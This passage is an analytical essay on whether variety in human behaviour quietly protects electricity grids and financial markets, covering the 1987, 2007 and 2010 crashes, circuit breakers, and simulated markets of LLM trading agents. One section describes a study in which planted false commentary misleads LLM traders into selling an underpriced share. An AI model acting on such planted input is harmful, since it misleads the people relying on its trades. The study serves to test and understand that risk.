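# Does variety in human behaviour act as a hidden safety margin?

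## The claim and how variety could protect a system

People who do the same job rarely do it in the same way. Two traders who read the same bad news sell at different moments, and a third doesn't sell at all. Drivers behind a braking lorry brake at slightly different times. *Behavioural diversity* means these differences between individuals in how they respond to the same situation. Organisations mostly treat it as a nuisance and spend a good deal on training and checklists to get rid of it.

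Some researchers think that variety in human behaviour protects markets, roads and institutions, although nobody put it there for that purpose, and that this protection disappears when copies of a few AI systems replace many people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that the mistakes of many human decision-makers are scattered, and that handing the decisions to a handful of similar models turns them into a few shared mistakes. It cites an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88% of the market in which businesses buy access to large language models (LLMs, AI systems trained on large amounts of text and used as the core of many products). The extreme case is a *monoculture*, a population that shares one variety, design or algorithm. The term comes from farming.

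In engineering, a safety margin is the gap between the load a structure can bear and the load it normally carries. A bridge designer chooses this margin, records it and checks it. A *hidden* safety margin is protection that a system has in practice but that nobody designed, measures or counts on. It can shrink unnoticed, even while the usual statistics improve. *The flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), an essay on AI and productivity, illustrates this with a meta-analysis of 379 experimental conditions, in which AI help raised individual creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations but lowered the diversity of the group's work by 0.86. A manager who tracks only individual output would see the gain and miss the loss. Creative tasks are very different from braking or trading, so these figures show how a loss of variety can be missed but are weak evidence of how dangerous it would be in those settings.

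### A margin that engineers do count

Electricity networks rely on the same kind of variety, except that the planners know about it. Each home's demand peaks when the oven, the kettle and the heating happen to run together. As Pudney and Whaley (2018) explain in *After-diversity electricity demand of low-energy households*, a network built for one home's peak multiplied by the number of homes would be far too big, because households do not all peak at the same time.

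Cables and transformers have to carry the coincident peak, the highest total demand at any single moment. *Coincidence-Maximizing Customer Clustering Using Smart Meter Data* (Gálvez, Martos Venturini and Mondrzak, 2026) defines the *coincidence factor* as a group's combined peak divided by the sum of its members' individual peaks. A factor of 1 means that everybody peaks together. Engineers also use the inverse, called the diversity factor. In the data in Wang's university lecture slides, *EE455 Introduction to Energy Distribution Systems*, the diversity factor levels out at 3.2 once about 70 customers share a line. The line then needs to carry 1/3.2 of the summed individual peaks, or 31%.

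Demand from electric cars is spread out even more. Perotti, Lundblad and colleagues (2026), in *Electric vehicle charging under household power tariffs and spot prices*, analysed logs from 139 Swedish cars. The cars' individual peaks averaged 7.1 kW, but their highest combined demand was only 1.17 kW per car, a coincidence factor of about 0.16. CLNR, a British trial of new technology on local networks, proposed on similar grounds that planners allow around 1 kW for a customer with an electric car or heat pump, where the industry had allowed the equipment's full 3 kW rating.

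The margin is real, but it shrinks when the system is under stress. Pudney and Whaley measured 53 efficient homes in an Adelaide suburb, whose combined peak was 2.3 kW per home in 2013 and 2.7 kW in 2014. Almost all of the excess fell on a single evening, after an afternoon of 44.7°C. Heat raises demand in every household at the same time. Claiming that markets or offices have a similar hidden margin implies that they too have a coincidence factor (the ratio of the combined peak to the sum of the individual peaks), which nobody has worked out and which might rise under stress.

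### Four ways variety can protect

"Diversity protects" runs together several different mechanisms, and a system can have one of them without the others.

The best understood is averaging. A hundred people estimate the same quantity, some too high and some too low, and the errors largely cancel in the average. How well they cancel depends on whether the errors are *correlated*, meaning that they tend to occur together across decision-makers. Let N be the size of the group, s the spread (standard deviation) of one member's error, and r the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the group's average error is

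(1 − r)s²/N + r s²

The variance of the sum of all the errors consists of N individual variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r s². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error, r s² + (1 − r)s²/N. The second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first stays the same, so r s² is the *variance floor*.

With s = 10 and independent errors (r = 0), the average of a hundred people has a spread of 1.0. If r rises to 0.2, a fairly mild correlation, the spread becomes 4.6, and averaging a thousand people only reduces it to 4.5. At r = 0.2, no crowd, however large, has an average with less spread than that of five independent people. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to simulated traders that run on LLMs.

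Power engineers reached the same floor from their own direction. The traditional formula for the coincidence factor treats households as independent. Fürst, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Improved peak load estimation from single and multiple consumer categories*, added a correlation r between homes and got

c(N) = m + (1 − m)√((1 + r(N − 1))/N)

where m is a home's average load as a share of its peak. The fraction under the root is just (1 − r)/N + r. Suppose m is 0.3. For a very large group of independent homes, the network must carry 30% of the summed peaks; with r = 0.2 it must carry 61%. On meter data from houses in Gothenburg, allowing for correlation cut the error in the estimated coincidence factor by 76% to 96%, depending on the type of heating. Real households are correlated enough for the independent formula to mislead.

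People at work probably make correlated errors too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate teams wrote programs to the same specification. The technique is meant to keep a bug in one program from turning up in the others, but the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. A hundred copies of an AI system that always give the same answer have r = 1, so their average is exactly as good as one copy. The average of the hundred people with s = 10 and r = 0.2 has a spread of 4.6, so a single copy is more accurate than they are if its error has a spread of 4, and less accurate if the spread is 6. Averaging is therefore an argument against replacing people only when the replacement isn't accurate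 enough to make up for errors no longer cancelling out. It also works only when the outcome depends on a total or a mean, not when one bad decision is enough to cause an accident.

Staggering works differently, and applies to systems in which one person's action changes the conditions for the next. If every investor sells as soon as the price has fallen by 5%, they all sell at once. This is *synchronization*, in which many units act at the same moment in the same direction. If the investors' limits differ, the sales are spread out, which leaves time for somebody to buy.

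A power cut removes the differences in when people charge their electric cars, because every car that missed its charge starts charging when the power returns. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Mitigate Post-Outage Load Surges*, studied 30,046 outages in Indianapolis. They estimate that, at 30% electric car penetration, the cars' share of the evening surge grows from about 0.3 after a one-hour cut to about 0.5 after five or six hours. In their projections for 2035, random restart times for cars, small thermostat offsets and quicker reconnection of solar panels together reduce the chance of exceeding the available capacity from 5.7% to 1.9% when 30% of the load returns within 15 minutes.

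British law already requires this kind of variety in electric vehicle chargers. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charger must wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its power, unless the owner cancels the delay. The delay is meant to keep large numbers of chargers from switching at once, according to *The future is smart*, an account of the policy by the law firm CMS.

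Spreading out people's limits is not always safer, though. If a hundred investors would all sell only after a 20% fall, none of them will sell after a 5% fall. But if a few would sell after a very small fall, their sales may push the price down to the next person's limit, and then the next.

Variety can also work as insurance, when a shock hits one type and spares the others. Ecologists use the term *response diversity* for variety in how the members of a population react to the same environmental change. If a city's buses are all one model, and a defect takes that model off the road one year in ten, the city loses every bus in those years. If the fleet is split equally among ten models, each with the same risk but independent defects, the city still loses a tenth of its buses per year on average, but it loses all of them only once in ten billion years. At least one model will be off the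 road in about 65% of years. Because these partial losses are common and a total loss is rare, a city that looks only at last year's breakdowns will be tempted to standardise.

The arithmetic holds only if the failures are independent. If all ten models use brake pads from one factory, a bad batch can disable all of them. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause disables many supposedly separate units at once. Counting the models will not reveal the shared part. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers or model families may overstate how diverse a set of AI models is. The same applies to people, since ten banks whose staff all took the same course may have fewer than ten independent opinions between them.

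Finally, disagreement can reveal that somebody is wrong. Suppose two inspectors each miss one faulty part in ten. If their misses are independent, then out of 100 faulty parts they will, on average, both miss 1 and disagree about 18, which a supervisor can recheck. Two inspectors with identical habits would miss the same 10 and never disagree. A supervisor who judged the pairs by how often they agree would pick the worse pair. Gradient Institute (2026), an Australian research body, writes that in a monoculture "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration".

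This mechanism is also a reason to add AI to a system. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that even an imperfect AI system is useful as a second check in a laboratory, provided its errors differ from human ones, such as waning attention or growing used to a risky shortcut. The AI adds variety only if it works alongside people, since replacing them removes several types and adds one.

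### Different, erratic or just bad at the job

Behavioural diversity can be confused with *within-person variability*, which means differences in how one person responds to the same situation on different occasions. Two doctors are diverse if one always refers patients early and the other always refers late, whereas a single doctor is variable if they refer early on Monday and late on Friday for the same symptoms. CLNR found both in household electricity use, which differed from home to home and from day to day within a home.

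Randomness within individuals and diversity between them protect a system in different ways. A thousand identical dice have no diversity, yet their throws vary independently and average out. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), AI agents (AI systems that take actions as well as producing text) had to share a limited capacity without overloading it. Three of the set-ups, all built on large models, had overload rates of 70% to 89%, well above what agents flipping coins would have produced. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, though differences in the personalities written into the agents' prompts may account for part of that. Randomness within each agent would have helped here, even if the agents were identical. But it would not protect identical agents from a shared weakness, since a shock that disables one disables all of them. It also would not expose a shared bias, just as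 throwing the same die twice can show that its results vary but not that it is loaded.

Incompetence widens s without changing r in any useful way. Novices may even have a higher r than experts if the same situations mislead them all. They may also share a bias, an error that everyone makes in the same direction, which the variance formula leaves out because it measures only spread. Training that removes a common error makes people both more alike and safer. It is easy to wrongly count every departure from good practice as part of the safety margin, because all three sources of variety produce the same scatter of outcomes.

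### Three questions for every case

Lost variety is easy to blame after a disaster, so the explanation needs to be tested by asking whether the variety existed beforehand, whether its loss caused the harm, and whether speed, tight coupling or bad design could explain the outcome instead. In a tightly coupled system, the parts are so directly connected that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in.

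Home charging of electric cars is a good test case because there are logs of how people charged out of habit, and the 139 Swedish cars in them charged at scattered times. Perotti and colleagues simulated a Sweden in which all private cars are electric, and compared these habits with software that charges every household's car in the cheapest hours. Charging raised the peak of the median local transformer by 44% with the logged habits and by 166% with the software. The share of customers whose transformer overloaded at least once a year was 0.5% with the logged habits and 42% with the software. A fee on each household's own monthly peak reduced the rise in the transformer's peak to 70%, still well above the 44% from the logged habits, because households had lower individual peaks but still charged at the same time.

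That looks like a clear case of a lost margin. However, part of the jump comes from charging power, since the software could charge at up to 11 kW while the logged cars averaged 4.7 kW. A bigger problem is that the simulation used the actual prices of 2024, as if millions of cars could all move to 3 a.m. without raising the price at that hour. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, found the same assumption in 34 of the 38 simulation studies he reviewed. In his model of 100 German homes, half of them with a price-optimised car, fixed prices raise the local peak by 260%, after adjusting for the extra electricity consumed. When prices respond to the charging, the increase is 5%. The cars still follow one rule and one signal, but the price now rises when many of them charge at once, which spreads out the charging.

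On Hirth's account, most of the harm comes from uniform behaviour combined with a price that doesn't respond to it, and uniform behaviour alone causes much less. In his simulations, the peaks return where one neighbourhood has many more electric cars than the rest of the country, because charging on a single street hardly changes a national price.

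## Automated selling and shared strategies: the market crashes of 1987, 2007 and 2010

Share prices respond to crowding, as electricity prices do in Hirth's model of car charging. Every sale pushes the price down a little, which makes selling less attractive and buying more attractive. This usually steadies a market, but it stops working when large sellers follow rules that ignore the price or make them sell more as it falls.

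October 1987 and August 2007, when many investors followed similar strategies, are better examples of lost variety than the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, when US share prices dropped by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. People who worry about uniform trading often cite the flash crash, but investigators' unusually good records of it show that it is a weaker example than its reputation suggests.

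### Futures, market makers and fast traders

The 2010 crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A futures contract fixes a price now for settlement on a later date. The E-mini settles in cash at $50 per index point, so one contract was worth roughly $55,000 in May 2010. A fund that owns shares can protect itself against a falling market by selling E-minis, because gains on the contracts help offset losses on the shares. Selling E-minis is much quicker than selling the shares of hundreds of companies.

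All E-mini trading runs through one electronic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The system lists offers to buy or sell at a stated price that nobody has accepted yet, and the amount on that list is the market's *depth*. Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so *market makers* buy from a seller now and hope to resell shortly afterwards for slightly more. They don't want to own the contracts, so they never hold many. Nobody in the E-mini market was required to act as a market maker, whereas some share dealers must always quote a price.

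*High-frequency traders* also hold small positions briefly, but their computers act within thousandths of a second and trade far more often. In the days before the crash, about 15 of them accounted for a third of all E-mini trading.

### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the report's step-by-step summary of the afternoon.

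Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled the market. By 2:30 p.m., the value of outstanding buy orders for the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund group, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started to sell 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion to hedge shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

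This design relies on trading volume as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. Suppose 50,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders buy those and resell them to one another several times, volume may double to 100,000. The program then sells 9,000, even though no one else wants to hold the contracts.

High-frequency traders bought about 3,300 contracts net, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell 3%. Other traders bought E-minis and sold shares or SPY (a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share), which carried the fall into the stock market. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only 200 to their net holdings. The joint report compares this to passing a hot potato. The price dropped another 1.7% in those 15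 seconds, and the volume of waiting buy orders fell to less than 1% of its level that morning.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could go through, and an auction set the price at which trading restarted. The price steadied and then climbed, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop. The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while the price was rising.

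Individual shares went through their own crisis from about 2:45. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to halt after a sudden price move, so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm had picked its own signals and thresholds, but the fall was large enough to trigger many of the halts at about the same time. The staff then worried that their data were wrong, that exchanges would cancel trades later, or that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. A significant number withdrew from the market completely.

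In some shares the only prices left were *stub quotes*, which dealers post far from the market price just to meet their duty to quote. People who had asked to sell at any price got as little as one cent a share, and some trades went through at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges later cancelled them. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their earlier value.

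### What the trading records show

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied records that outsiders rarely see: every E-mini trade made during the main trading hours of 3–6 May, with the account on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they behaved. An account counted as an intermediary if it

- traded at least 10 contracts on one of the first three days,
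- finished those days with a net position averaging no more than 5% of its volume, and
- strayed during the day from that final position by no more than about 0.5% of its volume.

The 16 most active intermediaries were classified as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. The classification used only data from the three days before the crash, so an account's trading on 6 May could not affect its label.

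The researchers classified the remaining traders separately for each day. *Fundamental* buyers and sellers finished the day with a net position of at least 15% of their trading volume, which is typical of institutions that invest for longer periods. Small traders dealt in fewer than 10 contracts. The rest were "opportunistic" traders, including those who exploit price gaps between markets.

| Group | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
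|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The high-frequency traders as a group held no more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers no more than 1,500, so they could not absorb an order of 75,000.

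To test whether any group traded differently during the crash, the researchers related each group's purchases, second by second, to price changes in that second and the previous 20. On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick (0.25 index points), while market makers sold about 14 more. As the price collapsed, the market makers' pattern changed, but the high-frequency traders' pattern showed no significant change overall. This is consistent with high-frequency traders behaving on 6 May roughly as they did every day, though the sample covers only 13 minutes and the test could have missed a brief change.

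Fast traders' everyday behaviour could make a fall worse. In a 2014 draft of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues give an example in which only 100 buy offers remain at a price of 1,000.00. Fast traders see that the offers are about to run out, sell to all of those buyers, and immediately offer to buy 100 contracts at 999.75. If other people keep selling, the fast traders buy back at the lower price and make $1,250 in total. If not, they can usually buy back at the price they sold at.

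The records from 3–5 May fit this description. High-frequency traders did 34% of the buying that accepted existing offers to sell, but 58% of it in the last 100 contracts before the price rose. On a calm day, trading like this speeds up a price move by a few milliseconds. In a falling market, it uses up the remaining buy offers sooner and makes trading riskier for slower market makers, so they hold even less. The draft concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

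It also shows that in the 13 minutes of falling prices, fundamental sellers sold about 84,000 contracts net and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. Opportunistic traders bought most of the remaining 34,000. In the 23 minutes of recovery, fundamental sellers sold even more, 110,000 net, and fundamental buyers bought the same amount. Fundamental buyers were already buying about ten times their usual amount while the price fell, but they couldn't keep pace with the sellers.

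### Sameness, a bad order or too little time

More variety among the sixteen firms would probably not have prevented the crash, although they all kept tiny positions and sold when those positions grew, a similarity that matters in a crisis. The gap between fundamental selling and buying was about six times the total that the intermediaries were willing to hold. If some had accepted larger positions and others smaller ones, with the same average, that total would not have changed. They needed more capacity, or partners who would hold contracts for hours.

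The design of the order explains more. In the previous year the same fund group had made another sale of at least this size, using manual trading and several programs that took account of price, time and volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The market was under stress in May 2010, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the seller had once spread its own sales as a varied crowd of sellers would. A single program with a minimum price could also have protected the market, so the mix of methods may not have mattered.

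The size of the sell order alone doesn't explain the 2010 fall. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) used about 400,000 orders in US shares from 2001 to 2005 to estimate how far a sale of a given size should move prices, then extended the result to the whole market. By their formula, the 2010 order should have lowered prices by 0.6%, but the actual fall was 5.1%. They suggest that the unusual speed of selling magnified it.

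The five-second pause supports the same conclusion, since the seller, the program and the fast traders were the same before and after it. But it came at the lowest point, and a pause triggered only by an extreme fall will sometimes come just before a rebound that would have happened anyway.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, instead attribute the 2010 crash to a broken link between markets. About a dozen US exchanges traded the same shares, normally linked by traders who buy where a price is low and sell where it is high. If those traders stop, a seller on one exchange can reach only the buyers there. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge), Yueshen reports that prices drifted apart across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices separated first were also the first to crash. At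 the worst point, somebody could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than buyers of SPY were offering. The fund group sold most of its contracts after the link broke, which cost it an estimated $99 million to $230 million.

This account conflicts with the joint report, in which traders who worked across markets passed the fall on from the E-mini to shares, so the link between the two was working. Both could be right if the link first passed on the fall and then broke, but in that case the break deepened a crash that was already under way. Menkveld and Yueshen themselves call their evidence "suggestive". If they are right, the market had plenty of variety among its traders, but the sellers couldn't reach it.

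The argument that sameness was to blame is strongest for the individual shares, where many firms had installed the same kind of safety device. The devices had different thresholds, but the shock was too big for those differences to matter, and people made the decision to stay out of the market.

### October 1987: many funds with one rule

*Portfolio insurance* was a popular way for large funds to limit their losses in the 1980s. Suppose a fund is worth $100 million and its managers want to keep it from falling below $80 million. Their rule is to hold shares worth three times the gap between the fund's value and that floor. The gap is $20 million, so the fund holds $60 million of shares and keeps the rest in cash. If shares fall 10%, the holding is worth $54 million and the fund $94 million. The gap is now $14 million, so the fund can hold only $42 million of shares and must sell $12 million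 worth. In practice, funds usually sold index futures instead, which had the same effect and was quicker.

One fund can do this without anyone noticing. When many do it, their sales lower the price, so they all have to sell again. A price that responds to crowding reduces it among the electric cars, but here it makes it worse.

The Brady report, published by a presidential task force in 1988, documented the result. Share prices fell on each of the three days before the weekend of 17–18 October 1987. By Friday evening, the portfolio insurers' rules called for sales of at least $12 billion, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Other investors could work out that more selling was coming. On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, and portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of futures sales, excluding those by market makers.

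Defenders of portfolio insurance answered that its sales were too small to explain the crash. Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with the strategy, pointed out that the insurers had sold only 0.2% of the value of the US stock market that Monday, and asked how selling one share in every 500 could cut prices by 20%. Other economists estimated that the sales should have caused a fall only about a hundredth as large. Some of these defenders had an interest in the strategy, but their reasoning followed the standard view of how much sales move prices, which came largely from studies of individual shares.

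Kyle and Obizhaeva reject the comparison with individual shares. Large bets arrive much more often in the whole market than in a single share, so they estimate that one day in the index market corresponds to about 225 days in an individual share. Selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is then like selling 5% of a share's daily volume on each of 225 consecutive days, which would be expected to move its price. By their formula, the insurers' sales would have lowered the market by 17%, compared with an actual fall of 32% over the whole crash. On this estimate, portfolio insurance was a major cause, but nearly half of the fall remains unexplained.

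They applied the formula to five crashes for which the size of the sales is known:

| Event | Who sold | Sales as a share of average daily volume | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1929 | Many investors who had bought with borrowed money | 265% | 46% | 25% |
| October 1987 | Portfolio insurers | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| Three days later | One seller, George Soros according to the press | 2.3% | 6% | 22% |
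| January 2008 | One bank, Société Générale | 28% | 11% | 9% |
| May 2010 | One mutual fund group | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5% |

The two short crashes with quick recoveries, in 2010 and three days after the main 1987 crash, exceeded their predicted size by the widest margin. Each came from one seller in a hurry, and neither required many traders to share a strategy. In 1929, by contrast, people tried to spread the forced sales over several weeks, some investors had kept money aside to buy after a fall, and prices dropped only about half as much as predicted. Five events are too few to establish a rule, and the markets of 1929 differed from today's in many ways, but the pattern suggests that spreading sales out limits price falls.

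Human traders did not stabilise the market in 1987 either. Some dealers in shares that traded outside the main exchanges stopped answering their telephones. The economist Robert Shiller surveyed investors immediately after the crash, and most attributed it to the psychology of other investors. This looks like *herding*, which means copying others instead of acting on one's own information, although the survey can't show how much of the selling came from it. Kyle and Obizhaeva think the crash can be explained without psychology, since mechanical selling on this scale would have lowered prices anyway. Either way, traders who usually behaved differently from one another mostly did the same thing that day.

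### August 2007: different firms with similar portfolios

In the week of 6 August 2007, several successful quantitative hedge funds lost large sums at the same time. These funds use statistical models to buy shares that look too cheap and bet against shares that look too expensive. The two kinds of bet are meant to cancel out movements of the whole market, so the funds expected to be safe from a general fall. But at first they lost money while the market was rising, with the S&P 500 up on both the Tuesday and the Wednesday.

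Quantitative funds kept their holdings secret, so for *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo ran a simple strategy of the same type on actual share prices. It bought the previous day's losers and bet against the winners. The strategy lost 6.9% in three days, from Tuesday to Thursday, and regained 5.9% on the Friday.

Khandani and Lo infer that one large fund had to sell its portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses in another market. Its sales pushed down the shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases pushed up the shares they had bet against. Those funds lost money, and their own risk limits forced them to reduce their positions by making the same trades. The Friday rebound fits this explanation, because losses caused by bad news about the companies would not have reversed within days. Khandani and Lo consider it incidental that computers had picked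 the shares, since human investors with the same portfolio and the same borrowing would have suffered the same losses.

Of the three crashes, the one in 2007 comes closest to the loss of a hidden safety margin. Each firm could measure how well it had spread its own risks, but not how much its holdings overlapped with those of its competitors. The overlap had probably grown as more money went into the same opportunities. The average daily return on Khandani and Lo's simple strategy fell from over 1% in 1995 to under 0.2% in 2007, and funds could make up for thinner profits by borrowing more. If the funds had held different portfolios, the first fund's forced sale would have hurt mainly that fund.

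The evidence is indirect, though. Kyle and Obizhaeva left August 2007 out of their study because nobody has published the size of the sales. Similar holdings explain how the losses spread from one fund to the next, but borrowing also contributed, since funds without debts could have waited for prices to recover that Friday instead of selling at the worst time. Regulators now have a similar worry about traders who rely on the same LLM.

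### Stopping everyone at once

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading, or limits how far a price can move, once prices have changed by a set amount. The Brady report recommended such rules, and US exchanges introduced market-wide ones in 1988. None of them tripped on 6 May 2010. Within weeks, regulators and exchanges added a breaker for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five.

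Circuit breakers deliberately make all traders behave the same way. In 2010, each dealer's own safety system removed a potential buyer from the market while sellers kept trading. The exchange's pause in the E-mini stopped buyers and sellers together, so it gave traders time without changing the balance between the two sides. For this reason, Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses followed by an organised reopening in their 2014 draft.

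Circuit breakers have a mixed record elsewhere. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Both limits tripped that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The authorities then suspended the rule. The usual explanation is a *magnet effect*, in which investors rush to sell before a halt can trap them. The limits were only two percentage points apart, so investors had little reason to wait. A single threshold that everyone knows can therefore lead investors to sell at the same time, even though it is meant to prevent such selling.

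Breakers on individual shares can also cut the links between markets. On 24 August 2015 they halted trading 1,278 times in 471 US shares and funds, according to SEC staff. With many shares halted, traders struggled to value the funds that held them, and some of those funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on four days, each time after a 7% fall. A working group from the exchanges and the financial industry concluded that the halts had calmed trading and done no harm, though its members were judging their own rules. Prices kept falling after some of the halts, and on 16 March the S&P 500 closed 12% down. The 15-minute halts gave investors time to think, but investors had good reasons to sell. A pause is more useful in a crash like that of 2010, when there are buyers who need a little more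 time to arrive.

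## AI trading agents that reason alike

The quantitative funds of August 2007 held similar shares without knowing it. Financial regulators worry that this will happen again if many firms base their trades on the same few LLMs. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). That April the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote that advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock.

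Private investors may add to the overlap. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of British adults had used AI in the previous year to help manage their money.

The warnings are about the future. Hansen and Lee (2025) point out in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* that adoption is too recent for its effects to be visible, and that they would also be hard to separate from those of human behaviour. Researchers have therefore tested LLMs in simulated markets and laboratory games.

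### How similar the models are

Ross and colleagues tried to measure the correlation between different LLMs' behaviour, which determines the variance floor. They gave seven models the same 64 descriptions of a market, which varied in the gap between the price and the share's true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Each model responded to each description five times with an order to buy or sell, and the researchers averaged the five responses.

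For each model, they then fitted a line that predicts its order size from the gap alone. Suppose a model usually buys 10 shares when the price is $20 too low, but buys 14 in one scenario. The extra 4 shares are the *non-corrective* part of its behaviour, which the gap doesn't explain. A rising price or optimistic analysts might account for them. If the non-corrective parts are correlated across models, they push the price in the same direction however many models are trading.

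The residuals were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Together, a pair's average capability and whether the same company made both models explained 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation across the 21 pairs, depending on the capability score used. Sharing a maker had no significant separate effect. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from several providers does not address the main source of similarity.

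The variance of non-corrective behaviour was 0.021 for a single model and levelled off at 0.010 for the average of a very large group. The ratio implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between models. With that much correlation, averaging even a very large number of models reduces the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones would.

Not all of this similarity is harmful. The fitted line removes only the response to the price gap, so if every model sensibly buys a little more after good news from analysts, that also counts as correlation. Averaging five answers reduces the random variation that single agents would show in a real market. Correlation may rise with capability partly because the weakest models give erratic answers, which don't correlate with other models' answers. The sample is also small, since the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing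 in six pairs.

A bigger gap for the question of a hidden safety margin is that nobody gave the 64 scenarios to people. Human traders read the same news and often have the same training. Their correlation could be 0.1 or 0.6, and without that number we can't tell whether replacing them with LLMs would raise or lower the floor.

### Markets full of copies

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues had LLM agents trade a single share for 100 rounds. The share's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each market contained copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 Flash model) alongside *noise traders*, programs that buy and sell random amounts. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the average net order.

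For all three models, the price stayed closer to the true value as the LLMs' share of the traders rose. When every trader was an LLM, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. The error was smaller for models that traded more heavily on a given gap between price and true value. Sonnet, which scored highest on the general tests, traded most cautiously. Acting alike helped here because traders who all buy an underpriced share at once correct its price quickly.

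But the noise traders were easy to beat, because they traded at random while the LLM agents received a noisy estimate of the true value. People with the same estimate would surely have beaten the noise traders too. The experiment compares informed traders with random ones, so it provides little evidence about what happens when LLMs replace informed humans.

The result reversed when the researchers added false commentary. In every round, each agent received eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. If the displayed value is 120 and the price is 105, an agent that accepts the commentary values the share at about 92 to 96 and sells, although the share is worth 15 more than its price. In a market with only LLMs, the average error was five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. The proportion of orders that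 moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% under bland, mixed commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

The shared news probably did more of the damage than the shared model. Models from two companies all went badly wrong when they received the same eight false comments. By the study's breakdown, mixing model families removes only the part of the correlation that comes from a common design, not the part that comes from a common environment. The study did not test markets in which only some agents saw the comments, or in which people saw them. Human investors facing eight unanimous reports might well have sold too.

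Unlike real firms, the simulated agents also all started with the same cash and the same number of shares, so they ran into their limits at about the same time, whichever model they used. Ross and colleagues identify these identical starting positions as the main shared influence in their ordinary runs.

### Ignoring the crowd

Traders can also become alike by copying one another. In 2009 the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published an experiment on herding with 32 finance professionals in London. The professionals traded an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each had a private signal that the value was high or low, which was right 70% of the time. They took turns to buy, sell or pass, and everybody could see the earlier trades. Hansen and Lee repeated the game with four LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

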